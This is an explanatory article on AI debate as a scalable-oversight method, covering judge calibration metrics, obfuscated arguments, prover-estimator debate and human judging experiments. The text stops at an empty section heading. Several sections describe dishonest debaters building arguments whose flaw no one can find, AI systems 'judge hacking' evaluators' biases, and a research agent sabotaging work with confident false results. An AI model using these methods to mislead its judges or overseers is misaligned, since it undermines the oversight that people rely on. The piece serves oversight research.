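# Judge confidence and calibration in AI debates that reach wrong verdicts

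## What a debate judge does and how confidence is scored

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than their human overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The idea dates from 2018 and is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to check AI work that people could not easily evaluate alone. Supporters hope that a capable system with an incentive to find fault with its opponent will expose errors the judge would otherwise miss.

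Judges still get some debates wrong, letting the side that argued for a false answer win. In those cases, it is important to know the judge's confidence, meaning the probability or rating the judge attached to the verdict. If the judge put 55% on the false answer, a reader has a clear reason to doubt the verdict, but a rating of 95% gives no such warning. Accuracy counts both verdicts as equally wrong, so researchers need other measures to tell them apart, and the most common of those can miss the worst errors.

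### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself.

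Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At every step, the judge could have felt certain without knowing the next fact. For this reason, Irving and colleagues end the debate when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge thinks the answer is clear. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, because if it is still swinging at the end, the debate has not settled the answer.

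The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who lies should expect to lose, and training should push both sides towards the truth. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter for any particular setting, but they support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the algorithm can solve the problems in the class P. If an agent gives it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. Each further round of argument and reply extends the range of problems it can solve. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play lets the algorithm solve every problem in PSPACE,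 the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A short debate can do this because it follows only one contested branch of a very large argument.

The theorem assumes optimal debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identified a further assumption, that the honest strategy can simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps, and introduced protocols that need only a polynomial number. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, remain a practical problem.

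Language models in 2018 were too weak for a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to recognise a digit from six pixels, and it reached 59.4% accuracy when the pixels were chosen at random. They then used the classifier to judge a debate between two agents who saw the whole image. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge saw only these pixels. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, but either could choose a misleading one. The judge picked the right digit for 88.9% of the images. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier chose among ten digits with random pixels but only two in the debate. However, the researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar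 the win if any of them succeeded.

The remaining successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules allowed the agents to reveal only nonzero pixels. To prove that a digit was not an 8, the honest agent would have had to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white, which the rules did not permit. The honest agent could therefore know the correct digit but be unable to show the judge the decisive evidence. The judge's confidence also did not affect the verdict, which depended only on which of the two digits scored higher, not on the margin.

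Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, which could be the same. For experiments they fixed the sides in advance, and most later researchers have done the same. One debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, so the experimenter can count how often the judge finds the truth. The usual names, honest debater and dishonest debater, describe only this assignment, since a model may favour the answer it has to attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) contains the resulting objection that a debater convinced of the wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one, which would remove the advantage that the method relies on.

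### Consultancy and the hidden story

To learn whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers need a condition without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. The experimenters give the adviser one of two answers to defend. That answer is correct half of the time, and the judge does not know whether it is. The judge may ask questions and demand evidence, and decides when to stop. Later experiments with human and model judges kept this design, according to the survey of earlier work in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

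Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this common training method, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method rewards whatever sounds true. Consultancy exaggerates this danger on purpose, since an ordinary assistant is not told to deceive and may be right far more than half of the time. The even split between right and wrong answers gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. Because no one contradicts a dishonest consultant, researchers can also use consultancy to measure how sure a judge becomes after hearing only the wrong side.

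Debate and consultancy both need a judge who knows less than the debaters. In 2018, no systems with superhuman knowledge were available for such tests, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues did this with QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions on long texts. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters write. Debaters can include verified quotes, which the judge knows are word-for-word extracts from the story. This prevents them from inventing quotations, but they can still mislead by quoting selectively.

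The researchers took their questions from the hard part of the dataset. Most annotators who had only 45 seconds with the text got these questions wrong, while every annotator with unlimited time got them right. Each question came with four options, but the researchers kept only the correct answer and the wrong answer that annotators with unlimited time had most often marked as the best distractor. The stories were science fiction now in the public domain and averaged about 27,700 characters, far more than a debater could quote.

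Fiction also keeps a human judge from relying on general knowledge. This works less well for a language model, which may have been trained on the same public-domain stories and could answer from memory. Michael and colleagues flag this as a problem for future work with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) hid no text. It created the gap between debaters and judges by pairing strong debaters with weaker models, or with people who lacked expertise in the scientific topics under debate.

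### When a verdict becomes a label

Debate is chiefly a way of producing training signals. Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would take too much time, so they proposed training a separate model, a reward predictor, to imitate human verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a labelling procedure and examines whether a weak judge gives a better reward label after a debate than after consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. When verdicts are used for training, a wrong one rewards a model for a falsehood, and a reward predictor that learns from it can repeat the mistake on debates that no person will read.

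The harm a wrong verdict does depends on whether training uses the judge's confidence. If only the win counts, a wrong verdict at 55% confidence does as much harm as one at 95%. Irving and colleagues also disliked win-or-lose rewards because they give a debater that is behind an incentive to gamble, for example by making a misleading argument. They suggested letting the judge give one side any score between −1 and 1 and the other side its negative, so that a debater no longer benefits from a reckless move that worsens its average result.

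Michael and colleagues used a graded payoff of this general kind. They scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally assigned to that debater's answer. If the dishonest debater wins with the judge at 55%, the dishonest debater scores −0.86 and the honest one −1.15, a margin of 0.29. If the judge ends at 95%, the scores are −0.07 and −4.32, a margin of 4.25, nearly fifteen times as large. Increasing the margin with the judge's confidence is an improvement only if that confidence deserves the weight. Carro and colleagues describe "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit the biases of whoever evaluates them. A graded payoff gives debaters reason to influence the judge's certainty as well as the verdict.

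A judge's confidence affects what people do with the verdict. If it is 55%, they have good reason to look for more evidence, hold another debate or call an expert, but at 95% they are likely to treat the question as settled. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), illustrates misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, with a system that gives confident answers it knows are incorrect but that withstand human scrutiny. A judge who is nearly certain that such an answer is right has little reason to check it again.

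Irving and colleagues wrote, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Michael and colleagues built on this distinction when they argued that debate would remain useful even where it cannot settle a question, as long as judges avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". They asked judges for probabilities so that a judge could express doubt about a confusing debate.

### Formulas for confidence

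A judge is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy: of 100 verdicts given at 80%, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$\Pr(\text{verdict is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

When a judge chooses between two answers, the judge's probability for the preferred answer lies between 50% and 100%. Some experimenters ask for a rating instead. Carro and colleagues used a scale from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). A rating of 30 on this scale cannot mean a 30% chance of being right, because a judge who believed that would have picked the other answer. Such ratings can rank verdicts by confidence, but researchers must convert them to probabilities before testing their calibration.

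No finite experiment yields enough verdicts at every exact value of $p$, so researchers group verdicts of similar confidence into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of verdicts, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, acc$(b)$ the share of those that are right and conf$(b)$ their mean confidence. A score of zero is perfect. Michael and colleagues used bins ten percentage points wide, but *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticises the original definition for leaving the binning ambiguous. Guo and colleagues also give a maximum calibration error, the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin, for applications where the worst case matters.

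ECE is noisy in small experiments. If ten verdicts fall into the 90% bin, a perfectly calibrated judge will on average show a gap of about 0.07 there by chance. Human debates are slow and expensive to collect, so bins may well be this small.

ECE has a more basic weakness. A judge who answers 50% to everything, on questions where half of the verdicts turn out right, has an ECE of zero and has told nobody anything. Researchers therefore also use scores that reward a judge for committing to an answer when the commitment is justified. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

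$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A wrong verdict at 55% adds 0.30 to the sum and a wrong verdict at 95% adds 0.90. The logarithmic score punishes certainty much harder. In the version that Michael and colleagues gave their judges,

$$S = \log_2(p^*) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p^*$ is the probability on the correct answer at the end and $t$ the number of times the judge chose to prolong the debate. Leaving the length penalty aside, the judge who always answers 50% scores −1. A wrong verdict at 55% earns −1.15, one at 95% earns −4.32, and one at 100% earns minus infinity. Gneiting, in a set of slides on probabilistic forecasting, gives the same score with the sign reversed under the name ignorance score and credits it to Good in 1952. Readers have to watch the sign, since both conventions are current and,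 according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature treats lower scores as better.

Both formulas are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Simpler rewards fail this test: a judge paid in proportion to the probability on the right answer, and 70% sure of one side, does best to claim 100%. For the logarithmic score the proof is short. If a judge believes the distribution $Q$ but reports $P$, the expected loss compared with an honest report is

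$$\sum_{\omega} q_\omega \log\frac{q_\omega}{p_\omega},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative and is zero only when $P = Q$. The length penalty is the same for both reports and cancels. In numbers, a judge who is 70% sure but claims 90% expects a logarithmic score of −1.10, where honesty would bring −0.88, and a Brier score of 0.25, where honesty would bring 0.21.

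A user who wants to know which verdicts to trust needs one more measure. Set a threshold $\tau$ and put aside every verdict below it. Coverage is the share of verdicts that remain, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ o_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}|}$$

Raising the threshold normally increases accuracy but reduces coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a procedure for managing this tradeoff. The user sets a tolerable error rate, then uses a labelled sample to find the rule that keeps as many cases as possible without exceeding that rate. The result holds for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the sample. That condition would fail if the debaters had since learned new ways to persuade the judge.

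### Errors that average calibration hides

Even if a judge's ECE is low, we still don't know what share of the judge's high-confidence verdicts are wrong, $\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge \tau)$, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. We also don't know how confident the judge was on the wrong verdicts, for instance $\Pr(c \ge \tau \mid \text{wrong})$, the share of all errors made with high confidence. These two shares can be very different. For example, a judge who gives every verdict at 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated and makes few errors, but makes all of them with high confidence.

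A less extreme judge that is perfectly calibrated might give 100 verdicts, 80 at 90% confidence and 20 at 60%. Eight verdicts in each group would be wrong. Half of the judge's 16 errors would therefore be made at 90% confidence, and its mean confidence across all 16 would be 75%. Calibration requires only that errors at each confidence level be as frequent as that level implies, so a calibrated judge can still be highly confident in a wrong verdict.

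The example can be extended with 20 more debates in which the honest debater cannot refute the false side's case. The judge cannot tell this from the transcript, so it again gives 90% confidence each time but is right in half of them.

| Measure | 100 ordinary debates | 20 irrefutable debates | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 50% | 78% |
| Selective accuracy, threshold 90% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
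| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Logarithmic score | −0.57 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| Wrong verdicts | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Wrong verdicts at 90% | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 75% | 90% | 81% |

Accuracy at 90% confidence falls only to 82%, and ECE rises only to about 0.07, a gap that luck alone could produce in a bin of ten verdicts. But in the added debates, the judge's verdicts at 90% confidence are no more accurate than a coin flip. All ten new errors are at 90% confidence, which raises the number of errors at that level from 8 to 18. Those 18 make up 69% of all mistakes. The Brier and logarithmic scores react more strongly than ECE, but a reader who saw only the totals could not tell a slightly overconfident judge from one who is excellent on most debates and no better than chance on a few. Maximum calibration error does not separate them either,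 because the good and bad verdicts share a bin and average out to a gap of only 0.08.

ECE can even be exactly zero. If the judge states 90% confidence in every debate, and is right in all 80 ordinary debates but still only 10 of the 20 irrefutable ones, then 90 of the 100 verdicts in the bin are right. This matches the stated 90% because underconfidence in the ordinary debates cancels out overconfidence in the irrefutable ones. The bin still contains ten confident errors, all in the irrefutable debates.

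The mix of debates can also change. A test set may contain few irrefutable cases, but a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to produce more of them. If there were 80 instead of 20, accuracy at 90% confidence would drop to 70% and ECE would reach 0.18. ECE would then show the problem, but a debater trained against that judge would already have been rewarded 40 times for falsehoods the judge confidently accepted.

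If a developer learns that verdicts given at 90% confidence are right 82% of the time, a simple rule can replace one figure with the other. This returns the ECE of the 120 verdicts to zero, but the wrong verdicts remain. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores rarely changes which cases pass a threshold, so it can do little about high-confidence errors that rank alongside correct answers. In the example, verdicts in the irrefutable debates, which are right half of the time, still rank above the hesitant verdicts, which are right 60% of the time, so discarding the least confident verdicts removes the more accurate group. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that improvement has to come from scores that can reorder the cases, which requires information beyond the original confidence.

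For debate, that information would have to identify the cases in which the honest side's silence is not evidence for the other side's claim. The original proposal treats a debater's failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true, so a judge who follows it will be most confident where a falsehood has gone unanswered. Michael and colleagues mention a more cautious rule for judges who cannot yet rely on the debaters' skill, which is to decide a debate only when one side has given positive proof of its answer. The judge would then leave many more questions undecided, including some that the honest debater deserved to win.

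## Obfuscated arguments and how sure a judge should be

Waiting for positive proof protects a judge only if a dishonest debater cannot produce something that looks like proof. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that human debaters often could do this. The debaters built long arguments for false answers in which almost every step was sound, and opponents who knew the answer was false could not find the bad step. Such an argument should make a judge barely more confident in its conclusion, but several natural ways of reasoning would make the judge at least 90% confident.

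### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* the debates that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people in every role. The debaters understood physics well, but the judges did not. Most questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes with the debate.

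Free-text debates fell well short of this, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the conversation away from weak points, so the team made the debaters break their answers into a few short claims. An opponent could object to a claim, and the next round dealt only with that objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, very narrow disagreement.

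Another rule, cross-examination, dealt with shifting definitions. A debater might use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one round and the ice plus its air bubble in another. Cross-examination let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the original statement was made, so the copy could not fit its answer to later rounds. Human debaters could only approximate this, for example by going back to an earlier round when an answer was surprising.

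Under these rules, the judge sees a single path through a large tree of claims and accepts the rest because nobody challenged it. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that a transcript should convince a judge only if the judge assumes the debaters played well everywhere else. The team built this assumption into its instructions, telling judges that if a debate ended with no objection outstanding, they should suppose no obvious objection existed to the remaining claims. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this was the wrong way to update, but had not worked out the right one.

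Barnes ran into the difficulty while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The honest side could argue that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not find a flaw in it.

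### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). Neither side knows which steps are bad, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with factoring. Two debaters are asked whether the product of two very large primes is itself prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it is not, so both know the answer. However, nobody knows a fast way to find the two factors, and RSA encryption relies on this for its security. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he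 would have to find a factor to say which. If he challenges a range at random, Alice divides it again and makes the same claims about the parts. For a product of two 1,024-bit primes, halving the range each time takes about a thousand rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing right in every round is less than one in $10^{300}$.

Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but doubt that it would fool a judge. The honest debater could point out that a short proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about an astronomical number of possible factors. Their physics arguments had no such obvious weakness. To make an argument like these, a debater looks for a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both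 assertions in the same way.

The method works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A whose truth neither debater knows, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is, so neither debater knows which one is false. A similar split turns any false assertion into one true and one false assertion, and any true assertion into two true ones. After seven rounds of splitting, the debater has 128 assertions, and exactly one is false.

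Barnes and Christiano believed that a debater could do this for every physics question they had studied. They published argument trees for several, including the iceberg, and found no easy way to locate the mistake without reading every claim. Two of the honest trees they drew up for comparison had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in, so length alone did not show that an argument was dishonest. To side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of one small claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

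The evidence consists of worked examples, not counts of judges' verdicts. Barnes told Filan that the team had looked over a number of these arguments and found them convincing, but had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. The examples show that skilled people can write such arguments, but not how often a judge would accept one or with what confidence.

### What a calibrated judge should believe

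Take an argument with 100 steps and a judge who starts at 50%. If the conclusion is true, every step is sound. If it is false, exactly one step is bad, and nobody knows which. The judge picks a step at random, checks it without error and finds it sound. This was certain to happen if the conclusion is true, and had a 99% chance of happening if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{one sound step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.5025.$$

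The check has moved the judge's confidence by a quarter of a percentage point. After the judge checks $k$ different steps and finds them all sound, the probability is $1/(2 - k/100)$. Ten checks bring it to 52.6%, and it takes 89 to reach 90%. A judge with time for 89 checks has little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that if developers have enough compute for that many checks, they might as well have both debaters write out their whole proofs and have a trained model look for errors in every line.

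People often expect a false argument to be bad throughout, so a few sound steps seem like strong evidence that an argument is true. A judge who makes this mistake can reach 90% confidence much sooner. The table gives the judge's confidence for different numbers of bad steps in a false argument of 100 steps.

| Random steps checked, all sound | 1 bad step | 20 bad steps | 50 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|
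| 1 | 50.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 66.3% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 66.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A judge who expects a flawed argument to contain 50 bad steps will be nearly 90% sure the argument is sound after three checks find no errors. If a flawed argument would contain only one bad step, the judge should be 50.8% sure. A judge who assumes the wrong number of bad steps can therefore be overconfident even if the arithmetic and every check are correct.

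The opponent's silence can mislead a judge even more. Let $s$ be the chance that the honest debater would find and expose a flaw if there were one. When no flaw appears, a judge who started at 50% should move to $1/(2 - s)$. The original debate proposal in effect sets $s$ to 1, so the judge should be certain of any unrefuted argument. A judge who thinks that a good debater finds flaws eight times out of nine should be 90% confident. For the 100-step argument, where the opponent can only guess, $s$ is 0.01 and the judge should again be at about 50.25%. The judge can't tell from the transcript which value applies. A dishonest debater can say "There is a mistake, but I can't find it" about an honest proof, just as an honest debater can about a flawed one.

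Judges can also easily mistake confidence in each step for confidence in the conclusion. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being sound, there is a 37% chance that all of them are. For that chance to reach 90%, each step needs about a 99.9% chance of being sound. Few judges can tell 99% from 99.9% when the physics is unfamiliar, and a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 will on average find one "mistake" in a sound 100-step argument.

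If the judge distrusted every long argument that the opponent says contains a flaw, a dishonest debater could defeat a true claim with that accusation alone, without needing an obfuscated argument. Many true claims need long arguments when the audience is a layperson. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument short enough for an AI system to check can become far too long to write out when a human must be able to judge every step. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. An expert may rely on concepts learned from long experience, which a debate would have to replace with a long chain of simpler claims.

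A judge who reports 50% in all of these cases is calibrated and makes no confident errors. Researchers at New York University later hoped that such doubt would let debate fail gracefully. But a 50% verdict gives no reason to prefer the honest debater. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater who could always force a draw would be as worrying as one who could win, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless for training.

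### Prover-estimator debate

Obfuscated arguments become a problem when the rules require the honest debater to name the flawed step. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 protocol, avoids this by having the debaters write out the full argument, but it loses the efficiency of following a single branch. Prover-estimator debate keeps the branching and doesn't require the honest debater to name the flawed step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published it in 2025. Their main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability, a condition explained below. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors of the 2026 version.

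Alice is now the prover, who answers the question and breaks the argument into subclaims, and Bob is the estimator, who only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability for it. A random draw with Bob's probability picks true or false, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also gives a handful of subclaims whose answers settle the claim.
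3. Bob assigns probabilities to all the combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A second random draw, from Bob's new probabilities, fixes an answer for each subclaim and therefore for the claim above them. Alice gains or loses the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. If Bob had said 30% and Alice called that too low, she gains 0.7 when the claim comes out true and loses 0.3 when it comes out false.
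5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round, so a late gain can outweigh all earlier losses.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with the 100-step argument and presents all the steps at once. Bob gives the main claim 0%. He also says that exactly one step is bad and that each is equally likely to be bad, so he gives every step 99%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. She then has to pick a step and say that 99% is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 if the step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is the bad one, so her average gain is zero. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, and Alice can't exploit his ignorance because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

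More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can give estimates that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. His estimates can be wrong about particular claims, but they must be nearly calibrated on every group of claims that Alice can pick out. Otherwise, she could profit by betting against him, for example on a group of claims that he rates at 90% but that are true only half the time. Calibration on every group that she can pick out is a stricter standard than a low expected calibration error over all verdicts.

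The same strategy helps a dishonest Bob. If Alice's claim is true and all 100 steps are sound, Bob can still give the claim 0% and every step 99%. When a human confirms the step Alice chose, she gains only 0.01, even though Bob is completely wrong about the claim. The theorem therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever the probability of answering each subclaim wrongly is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of answering the main claim wrongly is at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

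A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so $\rho$ is 4. If Bob gave the claim a probability of 0%, he would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and Alice could point to that study.

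With $d$ rounds below the opening one, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. When Alice is often wrong, a good enough Bob can limit her expected reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers can therefore track her average reward and conclude that training has failed if it stays below the level expected of an honest Alice. If Bob instead challenged subclaims at random, with $q$ subclaims per round, he would need about $q^d$ debates to expose one flaw. For ten subclaims and three rounds, that is 1,000 debates, whereas a stable argument with $\rho = 2$ gives a useful signal after on the order of eight.

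Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. This is the same distrust the cautious judge shows, but limited to arguments that depend on every step. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

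The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure in the proof needs the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find Bob some other way. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which exceeds a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can offer only a few at a time. My 100-step example would have to run over several rounds.

### What the guarantee assumes about the judge

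In prover-estimator debate, Bob supplies the probabilities, and the human judge answers one small yes-or-no question at the end, without stating any confidence. The judge therefore never has to decide how far to trust a long argument. The theorem treats human answers to such questions as correct, defining the truth of the main claim as the result of a complete check that uses these answers for the smallest steps. If people are confidently wrong about some kind of small question, their mistake becomes part of that definition of truth, and a well-trained Bob would learn to predict it.

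The guarantee also holds on average, not for each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the judge's payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol, also built around how sensitive a claim is to errors in its parts, in which honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. The paper concludes that further progress will require relaxing the assumption, common to all earlier theory, that a protocol can use human judgement only as a black box.

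*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case that could depend heavily on such a result. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate and argue that it has learned to play the debate game well, that an agent that plays well is wrong in only a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps this fraction small after deployment, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

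In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues use prover-estimator debate to support the claim that good play leads to correct answers. They imagine an ideal process that explores every argument and counterargument and consults human judges on every branch. This process would take too many resources to run, so debate has to reach the same answers with fewer, and obfuscated arguments are the main way it could fail to. Prover-estimator debate was still unpublished when they wrote the sketch, and they left the space for evidence of stability blank. They think instability would make the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it returns no answer when an argument is unstable.

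They expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as a shared bias, will not. Developers could measure judges' errors in mathematics, where the right answers are known, though judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. The form of the debate can also hide an error from a careful judge. A debater might define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would have no reason to doubt it. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

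For the agent's finished research papers, Buhl and colleagues also propose holding several debates on each paper and using the paper only if it passes all of them. This works well against random judging errors. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing any one debate and the debates are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if it passes because the judges share a mistaken belief, it may pass all three, and the unanimous verdicts would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

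## Human debaters and human judges at New York University

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues at New York University ran 413 debates and consultancies in which human judges stated a probability for each answer after every round. This gave them a count of right and wrong verdicts with the judges' confidence in each, which the OpenAI physics debates lacked. Judges were right more often after a debate between two people than after a consultancy. But when they said they were nearly certain, they were wrong more often than their stated probabilities implied, even in debates.

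### From a single reply to an open-ended debate

Earlier experiments by members of the group had found that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY stories. Debaters could refute each other at most once, and judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters have less reason to make honest arguments if they never have to defend them. Judges who had skimmed the story may also have paid little attention to the debaters.

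In the 2023 experiment, the group hid the story from the judges completely and let them decide when to stop. Before reading any arguments, the judge gave a starting probability, which was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Both debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, after which the judge and debaters took turns. A speech could have up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotes, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Consultants had twice the space, so each round had as much text as in a debate.

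On each turn, the judge could ask questions. The judge also updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to continue. The judge saw the debaters' speeches only after both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. In some sessions, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human. The judges tried to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, and they learned that answer after every session.

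The group began human debates in February, then added consultancies in June and GPT-4 in July, by which time the pool of participants had changed. Judges in the later conditions may therefore have differed in skill or experience. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, human debate still did better than human consultancy, but the p-value of 0.0487 was only just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

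### What a confident error cost the judge

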